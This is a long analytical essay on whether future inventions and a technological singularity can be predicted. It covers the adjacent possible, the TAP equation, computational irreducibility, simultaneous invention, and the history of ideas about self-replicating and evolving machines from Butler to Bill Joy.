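
Conceptual innovation was one of MacIntyre's four sources of unpredictability. Another is that people can't predict their own decisions while they are still making up their minds, and those decisions affect everyone else. A third is that social life is like a game in which each player tries to predict the others without being predicted. The fourth is pure accident, which he illustrated with the old suggestion that the shape of Cleopatra's nose changed the history of Rome.

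All four affect inventions. A government may not have decided whether to fund a project, a company may mislead its rivals about its research, and Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin after mould contaminated one of his dishes. But such obstacles mainly make it hard to say who will invent something and when. They don't show that nobody can predict inventions better than chance, and MacIntyre didn't think they did. He also listed ways in which human life is predictable, such as timetables and statistical regularities.

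The wheel example is stronger, but it depends on the forecaster describing the invention by its parts. He could have predicted that someone would find an easier way to move heavy loads. He would not have needed the concept of a wheel, and he would have been right even if someone had invented the sledge instead. But this forecast is much less specific, and he could not have used it to predict potters' wheels, water mills or gears.

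The example also treats describing a thing as the same achievement as making it. This is nearly true of a simple wheel, but describing most modern technology falls far short of making it. In 1945, Arthur C. Clarke described communications satellites that stay above one point on the equator, and engineers launched the first one in 1964. Anyone who read Clarke's article could have predicted such satellites without inventing anything. The same is true of superintelligence. Good described an ultraintelligent machine in 1965, so MacIntyre's argument doesn't stop us from predicting that somebody will build one. The argument still applies fully to whatever the machine might invent using concepts that we lack.

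### Possibilities nobody can list

One could answer MacIntyre by listing all the candidate inventions without trying to name the winning one. The biologist Stuart Kauffman thinks this is impossible too. His term "adjacent possible" covers everything that doesn't yet exist but is one step away from what does. Each step changes what is one step away. For example, once people had engines and bicycles, the motorcycle was in the adjacent possible.

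*No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere* (Longo, Montévil and Kauffman, 2012) argues that nobody can list the possibilities of biological evolution in advance. In physics, predicting how a pendulum will swing starts with choosing the quantities that describe it, its angle and speed. All the possible combinations of these make up the pendulum's "phase space", and a law of motion determines its path through that space. Longo and colleagues claim that evolution has no fixed phase space, because it keeps producing new functions and nobody can say beforehand which ones will matter. Without a fixed phase space, a law of motion has nothing to apply to.

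Their main example is the swim bladder, a sac of gas that lets a fish float at a constant depth. They say it began as a lung. Water got into the lungs of some fish, leaving a sac of air and water that evolution could turn into a device for controlling buoyancy. Once swim bladders existed, a worm or bacterium could evolve to live only inside them. Nobody studying the lung could have listed that worm as a possible species without first thinking of the swim bladder.

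The claim is about uses, and it would be false if it were about arrangements of matter. Living things build proteins from twenty kinds of amino acid, so there are 20²⁰⁰, or about 10²⁶⁰, possible proteins that are 200 amino acids long. Longo and colleagues point out that the universe has had time to make only a tiny fraction of them. Yet a short computer program could list them all if it ran long enough. The list would not include what each protein is good for, which depends on the organism and its surroundings. Longo and colleagues hold that the uses of a part are indefinite in number and have no natural order, so no procedure could generate them.

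They support this mostly by arguing that nobody could name every new use that parts of the human body might evolve in the next three million years. We can't name all the environments our descendants might face, and we could never tell that the list was complete. The argument is persuasive but not a proof.

Longo and colleagues are writing about biology, but inventions seem similar, since people also keep finding new uses for old things. When Theodore Maiman built the first laser in 1960, he could use physics to predict a great deal about the beam, but not that supermarket cashiers would use lasers to read prices fourteen years later. It is therefore often much easier to predict how well a device will perform than what people will do with it.

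An incomplete list of possibilities can still support a forecast. A doctor who can't name every disease can estimate a 90 per cent chance that her patient has one of three common ones and leave 10 per cent for everything else, including diseases that nobody has described. Evolution also repeats itself. Longo and colleagues mention that octopuses and vertebrates evolved similar eyes independently, and they accept that evolution is not simply random. Someone who knew only that animals were moving around in sunlight would have had some reason to expect eyes to evolve.

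### Counting inventions without naming them

Kauffman's idea also led to an equation for the *number* of new things. *Reaction Diffusion TAP* (2023) traces it to an attempt to explain the explosion of new goods in the industrial revolution. "TAP" stands for the theory of the adjacent possible, and Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2022), in *The TAP equation*, write the equation as

*M*ₜ₊₁ = (1 − μ)*M*ₜ + Σ αᵢ C(*M*ₜ, *i*), where the sum runs from *i* = 2 to *i* = *M*ₜ.

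Here *M*ₜ is the number of items that exist at step *t*, and μ is the fraction of them that disappear at each step. C(*M*ₜ, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* items from *M*ₜ, and αᵢ is the fraction of those combinations that produce something new. It usually makes sense for αᵢ to shrink as *i* grows, because combining many things is harder than combining two.

If every combination works and nothing disappears, three items can form three pairs and one trio, bringing the total to seven. Starting from two items, the total goes from 2 to 3, 7, 127 and then about 1.7 × 10³⁸. With a lower success rate, the total barely changes for a long time before it grows rapidly. When Cortês and colleagues started with two items and let one combination in 10,000 succeed, the total took about 7,800 steps to pass ten billion, and nearly all the growth came at the end.

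The growth is so abrupt because each new item can replace an old one in any combination, which at least doubles the number of combinations available. Each wait for a new item is therefore at most half as long as the last. If the first item takes one year, the next takes at most half a year, then a quarter, and the infinite series fits into two years. The number of items reaches infinity at a definite date in versions of the equation with continuous time, but stays finite in the step-by-step version, though it soon becomes enormous.

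Anyone who trusted the equation could predict that many inventions would come without being able to name any of them, whereas MacIntyre's forecaster could describe the wheel but had no reason for his ten-year timeline. Some kinds of forecast are therefore possible even when the possibilities can't be listed, at least if someone can estimate how many there will be.

The date of the explosion is harder to predict. Cortês and colleagues studied a variant in which single items also give rise to improved versions of themselves, so the total number of items grows exponentially before it explodes. They conclude that it is "essentially impossible" to predict the timing until the explosion is under way. This seems a little too strong. In their example, improvements to single items add one per cent to the total at each step, and one combination in a million succeeds. When there are ten items, combinations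 account for about one per cent of the growth, and at seventeen items they contribute about three-quarters as much as improvements. Very precise measurements of growth would therefore give some warning, and anyone who knew the success rate could calculate the date from the start.

In practice nobody knows the success rate, and small errors can change the forecast greatly. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) gives a formula for a continuous version in which the wait is proportional to 2 to the power −*M*₀, where *M*₀ is the number of items at the start. Missing ten items in the count would make the forecast wait 1,024 times too long. It is also unclear how to count items, since a bicycle could be one item or several dozen.

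The evidence for the equation is also thin. *Is There a 4th Law for Non-Ergodic Systems That Do Work* (2022) reports that it "roughly" describes the growing complexity of tools since *Australopithecus*, and *Biocosmology* (2022), by the same four people as *The TAP equation*, also says that technological development has followed it. But many formulas produce a long flat stretch followed by a steep rise, so a rough fit doesn't favor this one over the others. The equation also assumes that there are enough inventors to try the combinations, and no number of inventors could try 10³⁸ of them. Cortês and colleagues leave a version with a limited supply of inventors for later work. Until that version exists, the explosion is best read the way Hut reads singularities in physics, as a sign that some other regularity takes over.

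### Rules without shortcuts

The physicist Stephen Wolfram argues in *A New Kind of Science* (2002) that even if we knew the exact state of the world today and every rule that governs its future, we might still be unable to predict anything faster than it happens. Astronomers can use a formula to calculate where an idealised planet will be in a million years without following it through every orbit. A computationally irreducible system has no such shortcut, so the only way to find out what it will do is to work through every step.

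Wolfram studied this with cellular automata. In the simplest kind, each cell in a row is black or white, and its next colour depends only on its current colour and its two neighbours' colours. Three cells can have eight colour patterns, and a rule assigns a new colour to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. One of them, rule 110, can carry out any computation that a computer can, given a suitable starting row. Wolfram concluded that almost no behaviour that seems complex to us can have an easy theory. If technological history is irreducible, the only way to find out what people will invent is to wait.

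In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld replied that scientists rarely want to predict every detail. They grouped neighbouring cells into blocks, gave each block a single colour, and searched for a new rule that worked on the blocks. For every possible starting row, running the original automaton and then simplifying the result had to give the same picture as simplifying the starting row and then running the new rule.

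Rule 146, for example, produces a detailed pattern that looks random. Israeli and Goldenfeld divided the row into blocks of three cells and counted a block as black only if all three cells were black. The blocks then follow rule 128, under which a block stays black only if it and both its neighbours are black. Solid black stretches therefore shrink steadily from both ends, and anyone can work out when a given stretch will vanish, without having to run the automaton.

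Israeli and Goldenfeld found a larger-scale rule for 240 of the 256 automata, but this is a less thorough answer to Wolfram than it sounds. Some of the new rules are about as complicated as the ones they replace, and nobody has proved that rule 146 is irreducible. Rule 110 was the only one of the 256 that they knew to be irreducible, and the predictable version they found for it is trivial. The pattern white-black-white-black-white can appear in rule 110's starting row but never afterwards. If we colour a block black when it contains that pattern and white otherwise, we can correctly predict that every block will be white from the next step on, but this tells us almost nothing about the system.

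In a longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld give numerical evidence that almost all automata of this general kind have a simpler description at a large enough scale. They did not prove it, and many of the simplifications may again rest on patterns that never appear. But their work does show that a system can be predictable at a large scale even when its details are irreducible. Wolfram's argument is therefore not enough by itself to show that nothing about the future is predictable.

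Air is a more familiar example. *Prediction* (2010) notes that the path of each of the roughly 10²⁵ molecules in an office becomes unpredictable after a few collisions. We can still predict the air pressure, because it hardly depends on which molecule goes where. *Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems* (2008) suggests that a predictive theory may depend simply on finding the right level of description. For technology, that level might be the cost or performance of a whole class of devices, which forecasters can try to extrapolate statistically.

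However, a larger-scale rule works only if the discarded details never change the large-scale result. Unlike a single molecule, which can't change the pressure in a room, a single invention can change a whole economy. A forecaster who ignores individual inventions has to assume that they average out, or that if one inventor misses a breakthrough, somebody else will make it.

### What physics permits

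The engineer Eric Drexler, best known for his work on nanotechnology, asks what known physics permits and leaves aside what people will do. In *My Critique Of Drexler*, Hanson quotes his description of this "exploratory engineering" as a study of "the timeless implications of known physical law". Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009) presents it as a way to find lower bounds on what future technology can do. Nielsen's arguments from relativity and quantum mechanics complement this method by setting upper limits.

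Drexler's favourite example is the Russian rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky. According to a book review on the website Fourmilab, Tsiolkovsky had shown by 1903 that a rocket burning liquid hydrogen and oxygen could reach orbit, though he had no idea how to build the engines, tanks or guidance systems. He used what is now called the Tsiolkovsky rocket equation. If a rocket expels its exhaust at speed *v*, using up its fuel raises its speed by *v* × ln(*m*₀/*m*₁), where *m*₀ is its mass with fuel and *m*₁ its mass without. With modern figures of 4.4 kilometres per second for the exhaust and 9.4 for the total speed gain needed to reach orbit, including losses to gravity and air, the rocket must weigh about 8.5 times as much full as empty. That is difficult but physically possible, and dropping empty tanks on the way up makes it easier.

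Someone who followed this calculation in 1903 would have known something important about the technology of 1957, when the Soviet Union launched the first satellite. This shows that people can reliably establish what a device could do decades before anyone can make it. It doesn't contradict MacIntyre, because Tsiolkovsky had already done the conceptual work. The human brain provides a similar lower bound for machine intelligence. It is a physical object that runs on about 20 watts, so physics doesn't forbid human-level intelligence, but this leaves open how far beyond that level machines could go.

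But knowing a lower bound on what is possible isn't enough to predict what people will build. In *Nanosystems* (1992), Drexler described molecular factories that would assemble products with atomic precision, and more than thirty years later nobody has made one. The abstract of his Oxford Martin School lecture, *Physical Law and the Future of Nanotechnology* (2013), claims only that the method can answer a "limited yet illuminating range of questions".

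Drexler has also made a bolder claim, which Edge's *Drexler's Law* gives as "Physical technology evolves toward limits set by physical law." If this were true, we could predict where technology will end up, though not when. It is true of some technologies over some periods, but people also abandon technologies far from any physical limit. Airlines stopped flying passengers on Concorde in 2003, more because of money and noise than because of physics.

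### Inventions made twice

The best evidence that somebody will make a possible invention comes from inventions that several people made independently. Newton and Leibniz each developed calculus, and Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace each arrived at natural selection. Charles Hall and Paul Héroult, working on different continents, found the same way to extract aluminium in 1886. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 such cases and argued that inventions depend more on the state of a culture than on individual genius.

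If that is right, MacIntyre's accidents matter less than they seem to. If Hall had died in a fall from a horse in 1885, the world would still have had cheap aluminium. We would expect simultaneous discovery if an invention becomes likely once its ingredients exist, as in Kauffman's adjacent possible. Simultaneous discovery also supports the hope that the effects of individual inventors average out, which large-scale forecasts depend on.

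Still, a likely discovery may not happen. Suppose a thousand people work on a problem separately, and each has a 1 in 500 chance of solving it within ten years. On average two will succeed. At least two people would solve about 59 per cent of problems like this one, so double discoveries would be common. But about 14 per cent would go unsolved, and a historian who later collected only the double discoveries would miss these and might call the discoveries inevitable.

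Ogburn and Thomas's list also can't include inventions that people could have made but didn't. Travellers had wheels and luggage for thousands of years, but wheeled suitcases became common only in the late twentieth century. Some of the listed discoveries are less independent than they look, because the discoverers had read the same books or heard about each other's work.

Knowing about the wheel did not guarantee that people would use it for transport. Craftsmen in ancient Mexico made small clay animals that rolled on wheels, so they had the concept that MacIntyre's Stone Age forecaster struggled to describe. As far as archaeologists know, nobody there used it to build a cart. One common explanation is that they had no horses or oxen to pull one.

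## How did evolving machines enter the singularity discussion?

Popper and MacIntyre wrote about what people discover. Other writers had already imagined machines that would change without any inventor, by reproducing and competing as animals do. Still others expected machines to overtake us by becoming clever enough to improve their own design. People who discuss the singularity often combine these two ideas, but they are separate, since a machine can evolve without being intelligent and can redesign itself without reproducing.

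*Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin, 2018) traces the idea of evolving machines back to the 1860s. Their book *Rise of the Self-Replicators* (2020) tells the story at greater length and describes today's debates about artificial intelligence as the continuation of a much older conversation. This is only partly right. Many of the resemblances they find are striking, but some of the early texts had almost no readers, and later writers could not have been continuing a discussion they didn't know about.

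### Machines that breed

People imagined machines that copy themselves before they imagined machines that evolve. In 1833 the German-born inventor John Adolphus Etzler promised a life without work within ten years. Taylor (2024) explains in *An Afterword to "Rise of the Self-Replicators"* that Etzler's machines, which nobody ever built, would use moulds to make almost anything people wanted, including more machines. Etzler expected their number to grow tenfold every year, so one machine would become a million in six years. His forecast assumes that every copy works as well as the original, and he did not imagine that the machines might evolve.

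Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859) supplied the theory of natural selection that Etzler lacked. Within a year the American botanist Asa Gray explained the theory by imagining boats that could have offspring. The owners would keep the best boats for each purpose, and one primitive boat would eventually have many kinds of descendants. Gray probably meant this only as an illustration.

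Samuel Butler, an English sheep farmer in New Zealand who later became a novelist, took the idea further. In *Darwin among the Machines*, a letter to a Christchurch newspaper in June 1863, he wrote that "we are ourselves creating our own successors". He argued that machines were developing far faster than animals or plants, and that people would eventually be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He expected the machines to treat us kindly while they needed us to feed and repair them. But he thought they might one day reproduce in ways we could hardly conceive, and he recommended destroying them all.

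The letter grew into part of Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), where he recalls that he enlarged it for a London paper in 1865 and that a second article on machines also went into the book. In the story, a scholar's treatise persuades his country to destroy most of its machines. To the objection that machines aren't conscious, the scholar replies that a mollusc isn't very conscious either, and that machines have advanced extraordinarily in a few hundred years while animals have hardly changed. His argument shows that present machines are a poor guide to future ones, but not that machines will keep advancing at the same rate.

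Another objection is that no machine makes a complete copy of itself. The scholar answers that red clover can't reproduce without bees, yet nobody denies that it reproduces. Machines already made most other machines, so they could reproduce as a society even if no single machine could. The comparison is imperfect because people designed every steam engine, whereas bees don't decide what the next generation of clover will look like. Butler's answer was that people believe they profit from making machines breed "better and better", so they keep doing it whether or not the result is good for them.

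Butler was confident that machines would surpass us, but much less confident about what they would be like. In *The Book of the Machines*, the part of *Erewhon* that contains the treatise, he imagines an ancient plant thinking about the first animals. The plant would have considered itself very clever if it had guessed that animals would one day become real vegetables. Its mistake is to assume that whatever comes next must resemble itself, and we might make the same mistake by asking what we would do in a superintelligence's place.

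It is hard to tell how seriously Butler meant any of this. Taylor and Dorin report in *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter of their book, that scholars disagree about whether he wanted to support Darwin's theory or criticise it. In another article from 1865, Butler treated machines as extra limbs that help humans evolve.

### Resemblance and influence

Around 1867 Alfred Marshall, later a famous economist, described an imaginary machine that was closer to an evo-replicator than anything in Butler. It learned by tightening the bands between wheels that turned together, and it could make other machines like itself. The copies would vary slightly by accident, and those best at finding fuel would tend to last longest. Marshall read a paper about it to a discussion society in Cambridge. Although the paper resembles what Turing, Good and Vinge wrote, it can't have influenced them, because nobody published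 it until 1994.

The narrator of George Eliot's *Impressions of Theophrastus Such* (1879) expects machines that can repair and reproduce themselves to take everyone's job and finally fill the planet with busy, unconscious beings. This is a definite forecast, though Eliot gives it to a pessimistic character arguing with an optimistic one. Butler complained that she had "cribbed" *Erewhon*. Taylor and Dorin think she could have reached the idea independently, because she had read Darwin's book within days of its publication and knew many of the scientists involved. They also think it possible, and perhaps likely, that she was alluding to Butler.

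E. M. Forster himself acknowledged Butler's influence. In his story *The Machine Stops* (1909), people depend on a global machine for everything. Disaster comes because the machine's repair system breaks down, not because the machine outgrows people.

In *Voyage to Faremido* (1916), a novel by the Hungarian writer Frigyes Karinthy, Gulliver visits a planet of intelligent machines. Taylor discovered the novel after he and Dorin had published their book. Six or seven machines build each new one in a factory, and they check every part so thoroughly that it has no faults. Such careful copying leaves little heritable variation for selection to act on. Von Neumann, who later designed a self-reproducing machine, was a schoolboy in Budapest when the novel appeared, but Taylor reports no link between him and the novel.

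In S. Fowler Wright's 1929 story *Automata*, machines learn to reproduce and to design their own offspring, and humanity dies out. Taylor and Dorin's *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity* quotes a passage in which Wright says that people in the early twentieth century could no more have conceived what was coming than the first ape to shelter under branches could have foreseen a cathedral. But Butler had described much the same outcome in 1863, so people evidently could conceive it. Wright's comparison is more convincing about the details of machine civilisation than about the takeover itself.

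In the other work, *The World, the Flesh and the Devil*, the British scientist J. D. Bernal imagined hollow globes in space, each home to twenty or thirty thousand people who would build new globes and compete with other globes for sunlight and asteroids. He argued that this competition would eventually drive some globes to other stars. Bernal used selection to *make* a prediction, because he could expect crowded globes to spread outwards without knowing how any of them would develop. He also thought people would create artificial life, but would let it evolve freely only in experiments.

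Three years later John W. Campbell published *The Last Evolution*, in which machines design better and better machines to fight an alien invasion. Humanity dies, and the last machine survives. In Campbell's story *The Machine* (1935), people on another planet build a thinking machine and tell it to make improved versions of itself. This is also the central step of the argument Good published thirty years later, in 1965. Good remarked then that people seldom made his point outside science fiction. Campbell is also the editor who supposedly told Vinge that he couldn't write about a superhuman mind, but their contact doesn't show that Vinge got his idea from Campbell's stories.

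### Turing, Good and von Neumann

Alan Turing, the British founder of computer science, made the clearest early link between Butler and the theory of machine intelligence in a 1951 talk. He argued that once machines could think, they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He said we should therefore expect them to take control at some stage, as in Butler's *Erewhon*.

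Turing made a definite prediction that machines would end up in control, the same outcome Butler had described, but he didn't say what they would do with that control. In Turing's version, the machines get ahead by learning and conversation, without having offspring or competing for fuel as Butler's did.

Good had worked with Turing as a codebreaker during the war, and they had discussed thinking machines, so Turing very likely influenced his interest in the subject. But Good's intelligence explosion doesn't depend on anything in Butler. It requires a machine that is good at designing machines, and one such machine could be enough, without a population, accidental variation or selection.

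Von Neumann, the source of the singularity remark that Ulam reported, had also worked out in outline by 1948 how a machine could build a copy of itself and pass on changes to its instructions. Taylor and Dorin explain in *From Idea to Reality* that he wanted evolution to produce machines complex enough to solve hard scientific and engineering problems. Ulam knew about this work and had suggested the grid of cells that von Neumann used for his detailed design. But Ulam mentioned only the pace of technology in his sentence about the singularity. Von Neumann may have connected the singularity with evolving machines, but no known record shows that he did.

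His theory of self-reproduction influenced Fred Stahl, an American student who read about it in *Scientific American* when he was sixteen. In 1960 Stahl wrote a small artificial universe for his university's computer, in which programs could copy themselves, mutate and eat each other. "With luck I might even observe a little evolution," he later wrote of his hopes. But a biology professor at the university showed no interest, and Stahl moved on. Taylor learned of the project only after publishing the book.

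### From lunar factories to nanotechnology

By the late 1970s several writers had suggested using self-replicating robots in space, although the idea had "acid-tongued opponents as well as supporters" (Freitas and Merkle, 2004, *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*). In 1979 the physicist Freeman Dyson wondered whether such machines could overturn the normal rules of economics, since one machine could start an enterprise that grew without further labour. He said he didn't know the answer, but predicted the question would be a central concern of the twenty-first century.

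NASA sponsored a summer study of the idea in 1980. The resulting report, *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, eds., 1982), includes a design for a self-replicating factory on the Moon. A "seed" factory weighing about 100 tons would dig up lunar soil and use it to build another factory in about a year. If every factory built another each year, there would be 1,024 after ten years. As with Etzler's machines, anyone can calculate this growth in advance as long as the copies stay the same.

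Taylor and Dorin report in *More Recent Developments* that the NASA team thought a machine able to survive and reproduce in unfamiliar surroundings would probably need to reprogram itself to some extent. An engineer who wants a replicator to cope with the unexpected may therefore have to let it behave in ways she didn't plan. The machines would evolve only if they passed such changes on to their copies. NASA didn't pursue the project.

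Nanotechnology researchers, who hoped to build things atom by atom, took up the study's ideas. *Architectural Considerations for Self-Replicating Manufacturing Systems* calls the NASA design a useful avenue but very complex, and proposes simpler replicators on the molecular scale. This documents the study's influence on work about manufacturing rather than the singularity.

Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) brought molecular replicators to a wide audience. Drexler described "assemblers", tiny machines that could build almost anything, including more assemblers. He warned that uncontrolled replicators might destroy the living world, though he didn't think assemblers would evolve automatically. He also expected artificial intelligence to do engineering far faster than people can. He argued that the outcome could be abundance or catastrophe, depending on how people prepared. He accepted,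 for the same reason as Popper, that nobody can predict the content of future science.

The roboticist Hans Moravec made a more definite prediction in *Mind Children* (1988): machines would become as complex as people within the next century and then surpass us. He welcomed them as our descendants and treated this as the next stage of evolution, in which culture and technology would take over from genes. He considered many of the intermediate steps predictable but the ultimate consequences unknown. His idea of mechanical descendants soon merged with the idea of self-copying spacecraft. *Self-replicating probes for galactic exploration*, a lecture that also draws on Freeman Dyson, cites Moravec for the possibility that our descendants in space may not be human by present standards.

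### From blind mutation to design

Mutations happen whether or not they would help, and natural selection can preserve only those that help at the time. Anatoly Dneprov's Russian story *Crabs on the Island* (1958) shows how selection might go wrong with machines. An inventor releases a self-copying metal crab on an island, hoping that competition for metal will produce better weapons. It works, but one of the evolved crabs kills him for the metal in his false teeth. The attack happened because the inventor had set up a world that rewarded getting metal, though nobody had designed a crab to attack people.

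In the stories by Wright and Campbell, machines come to design their own successors instead of relying on lucky accidents. Turing saw the advantage of design over chance in 1950, when he proposed building a simple "child machine" and educating it. He compared finding a good one to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. But an experimenter who found the cause of a weakness could probably think of a change to fix it, and so work faster than evolution.

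Suppose an improvement needs two changes to a machine's plans, and either change alone stops the machine from working. If each change happens by accident in one copy in a thousand, both will happen together in about one copy in a million. A designer who understands why the changes work together can make both in the next copy.

Vinge made a similar comparison in his 1993 paper. In natural selection, he wrote, the world acts as its own simulator, so the only way to test an animal is to let it live or die. People can ask "what if" in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that could run such simulations faster still would leave us behind as we left the other animals. Vinge used evolution to show how large the change would be, which is perhaps its main role in his version of the singularity. His argument doesn't require the machines to evolve by natural selection.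 He had also read the people who wrote about replicators. He discussed Drexler, cited Moravec, and listed among his references a novel by the physicist Hannes Alfvén in which people design a supercomputer that can reproduce.

In 1991 J. Doyne Farmer and Alletta Belin expected artificial organisms that reproduce and evolve to appear within fifty to a hundred years. They thought these organisms might speed up their own evolution by rewriting their genetic material, which would combine evolution with deliberate design. They also thought the effects on humanity and the living world could be larger than those of the industrial revolution or nuclear weapons, but left open whether the effects would be good or bad.

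In *The Next Evolution*, Taylor and Dorin call repeated self-improvement "a kind of supercharged evolutionary process". But machines that design their successors differ from machines that evolve by mutation in ways that matter for prediction. To forecast evolution by mutation, we would have to know which mutations occur and which of them help the machines reproduce. If the machines design their successors, we would instead have to know what the designers want and what they will think of, and we can't state their ideas in advance, for the reason Popper gave. However, a designer may want its successors to share its goals, as Bostrom's track hypothesis suggests, whereas mutation preserves goals only if they help the machines reproduce. The move from mutation to design could therefore make the machines' goals easier to predict, even as it makes their methods harder to predict.

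Selection continues even when machines are designed, however. If many machines are designing successors, the designs that leave the most copies will become more common.

### Dyson, Joy and the return of Butler

In 1997 the historian George Dyson, Freeman Dyson's son, borrowed Butler's title *Darwin among the Machines* for a book about the evolution of machines and intelligence. He saw intelligence emerging from networks of computers and people without anyone planning it, and he suspected that nature was "on the side of the machines". He described a general direction but did not make a detailed forecast.

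Dyson also claimed that Butler had foreseen the World Wide Web, according to Times Higher Education's *Perfection in grenade throwing*. His evidence was a letter signed "Lunaticus", which celebrates the "annihilation of time and place" and imagines enjoying the Italian opera from far away. But Butler's readers already had the telegraph, and it is easy to match one sentence by an imaginative writer to an invention that appeared more than a century later. To judge whether Butler could predict technology, we would also have to count the things he imagined that never happened.

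Around August 1999, someone posted the machine chapters of *Erewhon* to the Extropians, an internet mailing list for people who hoped to transform humanity through technology. Danaylov (2025) presented Butler's letter as an early vision of machines replacing humanity in *Samuel Butler and the Technological Singularity*. These examples show that people interested in the singularity have adopted Butler as a forerunner, but not that he influenced the people who developed the idea.

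The two lines of thought met most publicly in "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an essay that Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published in *Wired* magazine in April 2000. Joy drew on Drexler, whom he discussed, and on Moravec and George Dyson, whom he quoted. He feared that intelligent robots, engineered organisms and molecular machines could all copy themselves, whereas a bomb, he wrote, explodes only once. He didn't claim to know what would happen, but he thought the danger great enough that people should give up some kinds of research.

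Joy's argument depends on machines copying themselves, but they don't have to evolve. A replicator that made faithful copies of itself until it had used up everything it could reach would cause a predictable catastrophe.

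## Would selection among self-replicating machines make the future unpredictable?

The faithful replicators that Joy feared would be dangerous, but an engineer could work out what they would do. If their copies varied, her calculation would become less reliable with every generation. The argument that selection makes the future unpredictable goes like this:

1. Some machines copy themselves.
2. The copies occasionally differ from the original.
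3. Later copies inherit some of these differences.
4. Some inherited differences help a machine leave more copies.
5. So machines with those differences make up a growing share of the population, whether or not anyone wants them to.
6. So in the long run the population's traits depend on what has helped machines copy themselves, and not on what their designers intended.
7. Nobody can say in advance which differences will arise or which will help, so nobody can say what the machines will become.

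These assumptions are much weaker than Vinge's. The machines could be no smarter than bacteria, and nearly all the altered copies could fail, as long as a few worked. The machines also don't have to be alive. *The Selfish Machine* calls natural selection a "substrate-neutral" process, so it can act on steel and software as well as on proteins. People disagree about whether real machines would meet the conditions, but we can assume for now that they would.

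### A machine with its own plans

Von Neumann worked out how a machine could meet these conditions. A growing crystal also repeats its own pattern, but he wanted machines capable of "inheritable mutations", according to *From Idea to Reality*. His design has a constructor that builds whatever machine a tape describes, a copier that duplicates tapes, and a controller that tells the constructor and copier when to act. It also has a tape that describes the constructor, the copier and the controller. The machine reproduces in three steps:

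1. The constructor reads the tape as instructions and builds a new constructor, copier and controller.
2. The copier duplicates the tape symbol by symbol, without interpreting it.
3. The controller puts the duplicate into the new machine and sets it going.

Using the tape both as instructions and as something to copy avoids an endless regress. If the constructor had to build the new tape from a description, the old tape would have to contain a description of itself, which would have to contain another, and so on. Cells also use DNA in both ways, reading it to make proteins and copying it when they divide. Von Neumann had his design five years before Watson and Crick published the structure of DNA.

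The design also determines which changes a machine passes on. Suppose the tape specifies four wheels and a machine loses one in an accident. Its offspring will still have four, because the constructor follows the tape, not the parent's body. But suppose the copier makes a mistake and the duplicate tape specifies five. The new machine will have four wheels, because the constructor built it from the old tape, but its descendants will have five. Damage to the body matters to later generations mainly if it affects the copier, which might then garble every tape it duplicates.

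The tape can also describe equipment for jobs unrelated to reproduction. Changing that part of the tape leaves the constructor, copier and controller intact, so the altered machine can still reproduce. Freeman Dyson credited von Neumann with seeing why biological evolution can continue indefinitely. Organisms become more complex by changing and extending their genetic instructions, without redesigning the basic machinery that carries them out. A forecaster can therefore learn little about the first machine's distant descendants from its plan, since the tape could eventually describe anything the constructor can build.

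### How a faster variant takes over

Suppose variant A doubles its numbers every 10 days, and a copying error then produces variant B, which doubles every 9. After *t* days, A has multiplied by 2^(*t*/10) and B by 2^(*t*/9). The ratio of B to A has therefore multiplied by 2^(*t*/9 − *t*/10) = 2^(*t*/90), so it doubles every 90 days. If there is one B for every million A's at the start, the ratio must double about 20 times for B to equal A in number, since 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. That takes about 1,800 days, or nearly five years.

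For the first 900 days, B makes up no more than about one machine in a thousand, so an inspector who checked a hundred machines would probably miss it. Its share then rises from 3 per cent on day 1,350 to 97 per cent on day 2,250. Anyone who had measured both doubling times at the start could have predicted this rise, though predicting the date would require precise measurements. If B doubled every 9.5 days, it would need about 3,800 days to make up half the machines.

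Neither variant could grow like this for five years. A would double 180 times, and one machine would become about 10⁵⁴ machines, more than the number of atoms in the Earth. Shortages and breakdowns would have to limit the population. But if these removed the same fraction of A's and B's each day, the ratio of B's to A's would still double every 90 days, and B would take over just as quickly.

Chance matters most while B is rare. Suppose each B has a 40 per cent chance of breaking before it reproduces and otherwise leaves two machines in its place. B's numbers then grow by a fifth per generation on average, but a line that starts with a single machine has a two-in-three chance of dying out. With 50 machines, the chance that all their lines die out is less than two in a billion. So the takeover is predictable once B is reasonably numerous, but the first B may well disappear without anyone noticing.

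B's arrival is harder to predict. An engineer could estimate the date if she knew which change to the tape produces B and how often that error occurs. Suppose it happens once in a billion copies, and the population starts with one machine and doubles every 10 days. By day 270 the machines will have made about 134 million copies, and the chance that a B has appeared is about 13 per cent. By day 330 they will have made 8.6 billion copies, and the chance is over 99.9 per cent. But to make this forecast she would already have to know what B was, just as MacIntyre's Stone Age forecaster had to describe the wheel, and so invent it, in order to predict it.

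### Why the variants are hard to foresee

The engineer could try to test every possible change in a simulation beforehand. If the tape holds a million binary digits, there are a million ways to change one digit, and she might test them all. But there are about 3 × 10⁵³ ways to change ten digits, far too many to test. If each change helps a little, selection can accumulate them one at a time, without trying every combination, and arrive at a design that she never examined.

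The order in which changes occur can also affect the outcome. Suppose one variant bolts its parts together, another welds them, and each can reuse scrap only from its own kind. Whichever becomes common first will have more scrap to use. A welding variant that could have taken over in the first month might fail to spread two years later, when all the scrap comes from bolted machines. Two populations with identical ancestors could therefore end up very different.

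Even a perfect list of variants wouldn't show which would succeed, because success depends on the surroundings. Von Neumann thought it meaningless to call a machine good or bad, fast or slow, without specifying the "milieu" it operates in. Remmelt Ellen, who has helped run the research programme AI Safety Camp, gives a biological example in *Deconfusing AI and Evolution*. People who inherit two copies of a certain gene variant have sickle-cell disease, but those who inherit one copy have some protection against malaria. A single copy is an advantage where malaria is common, but not in a city without it.

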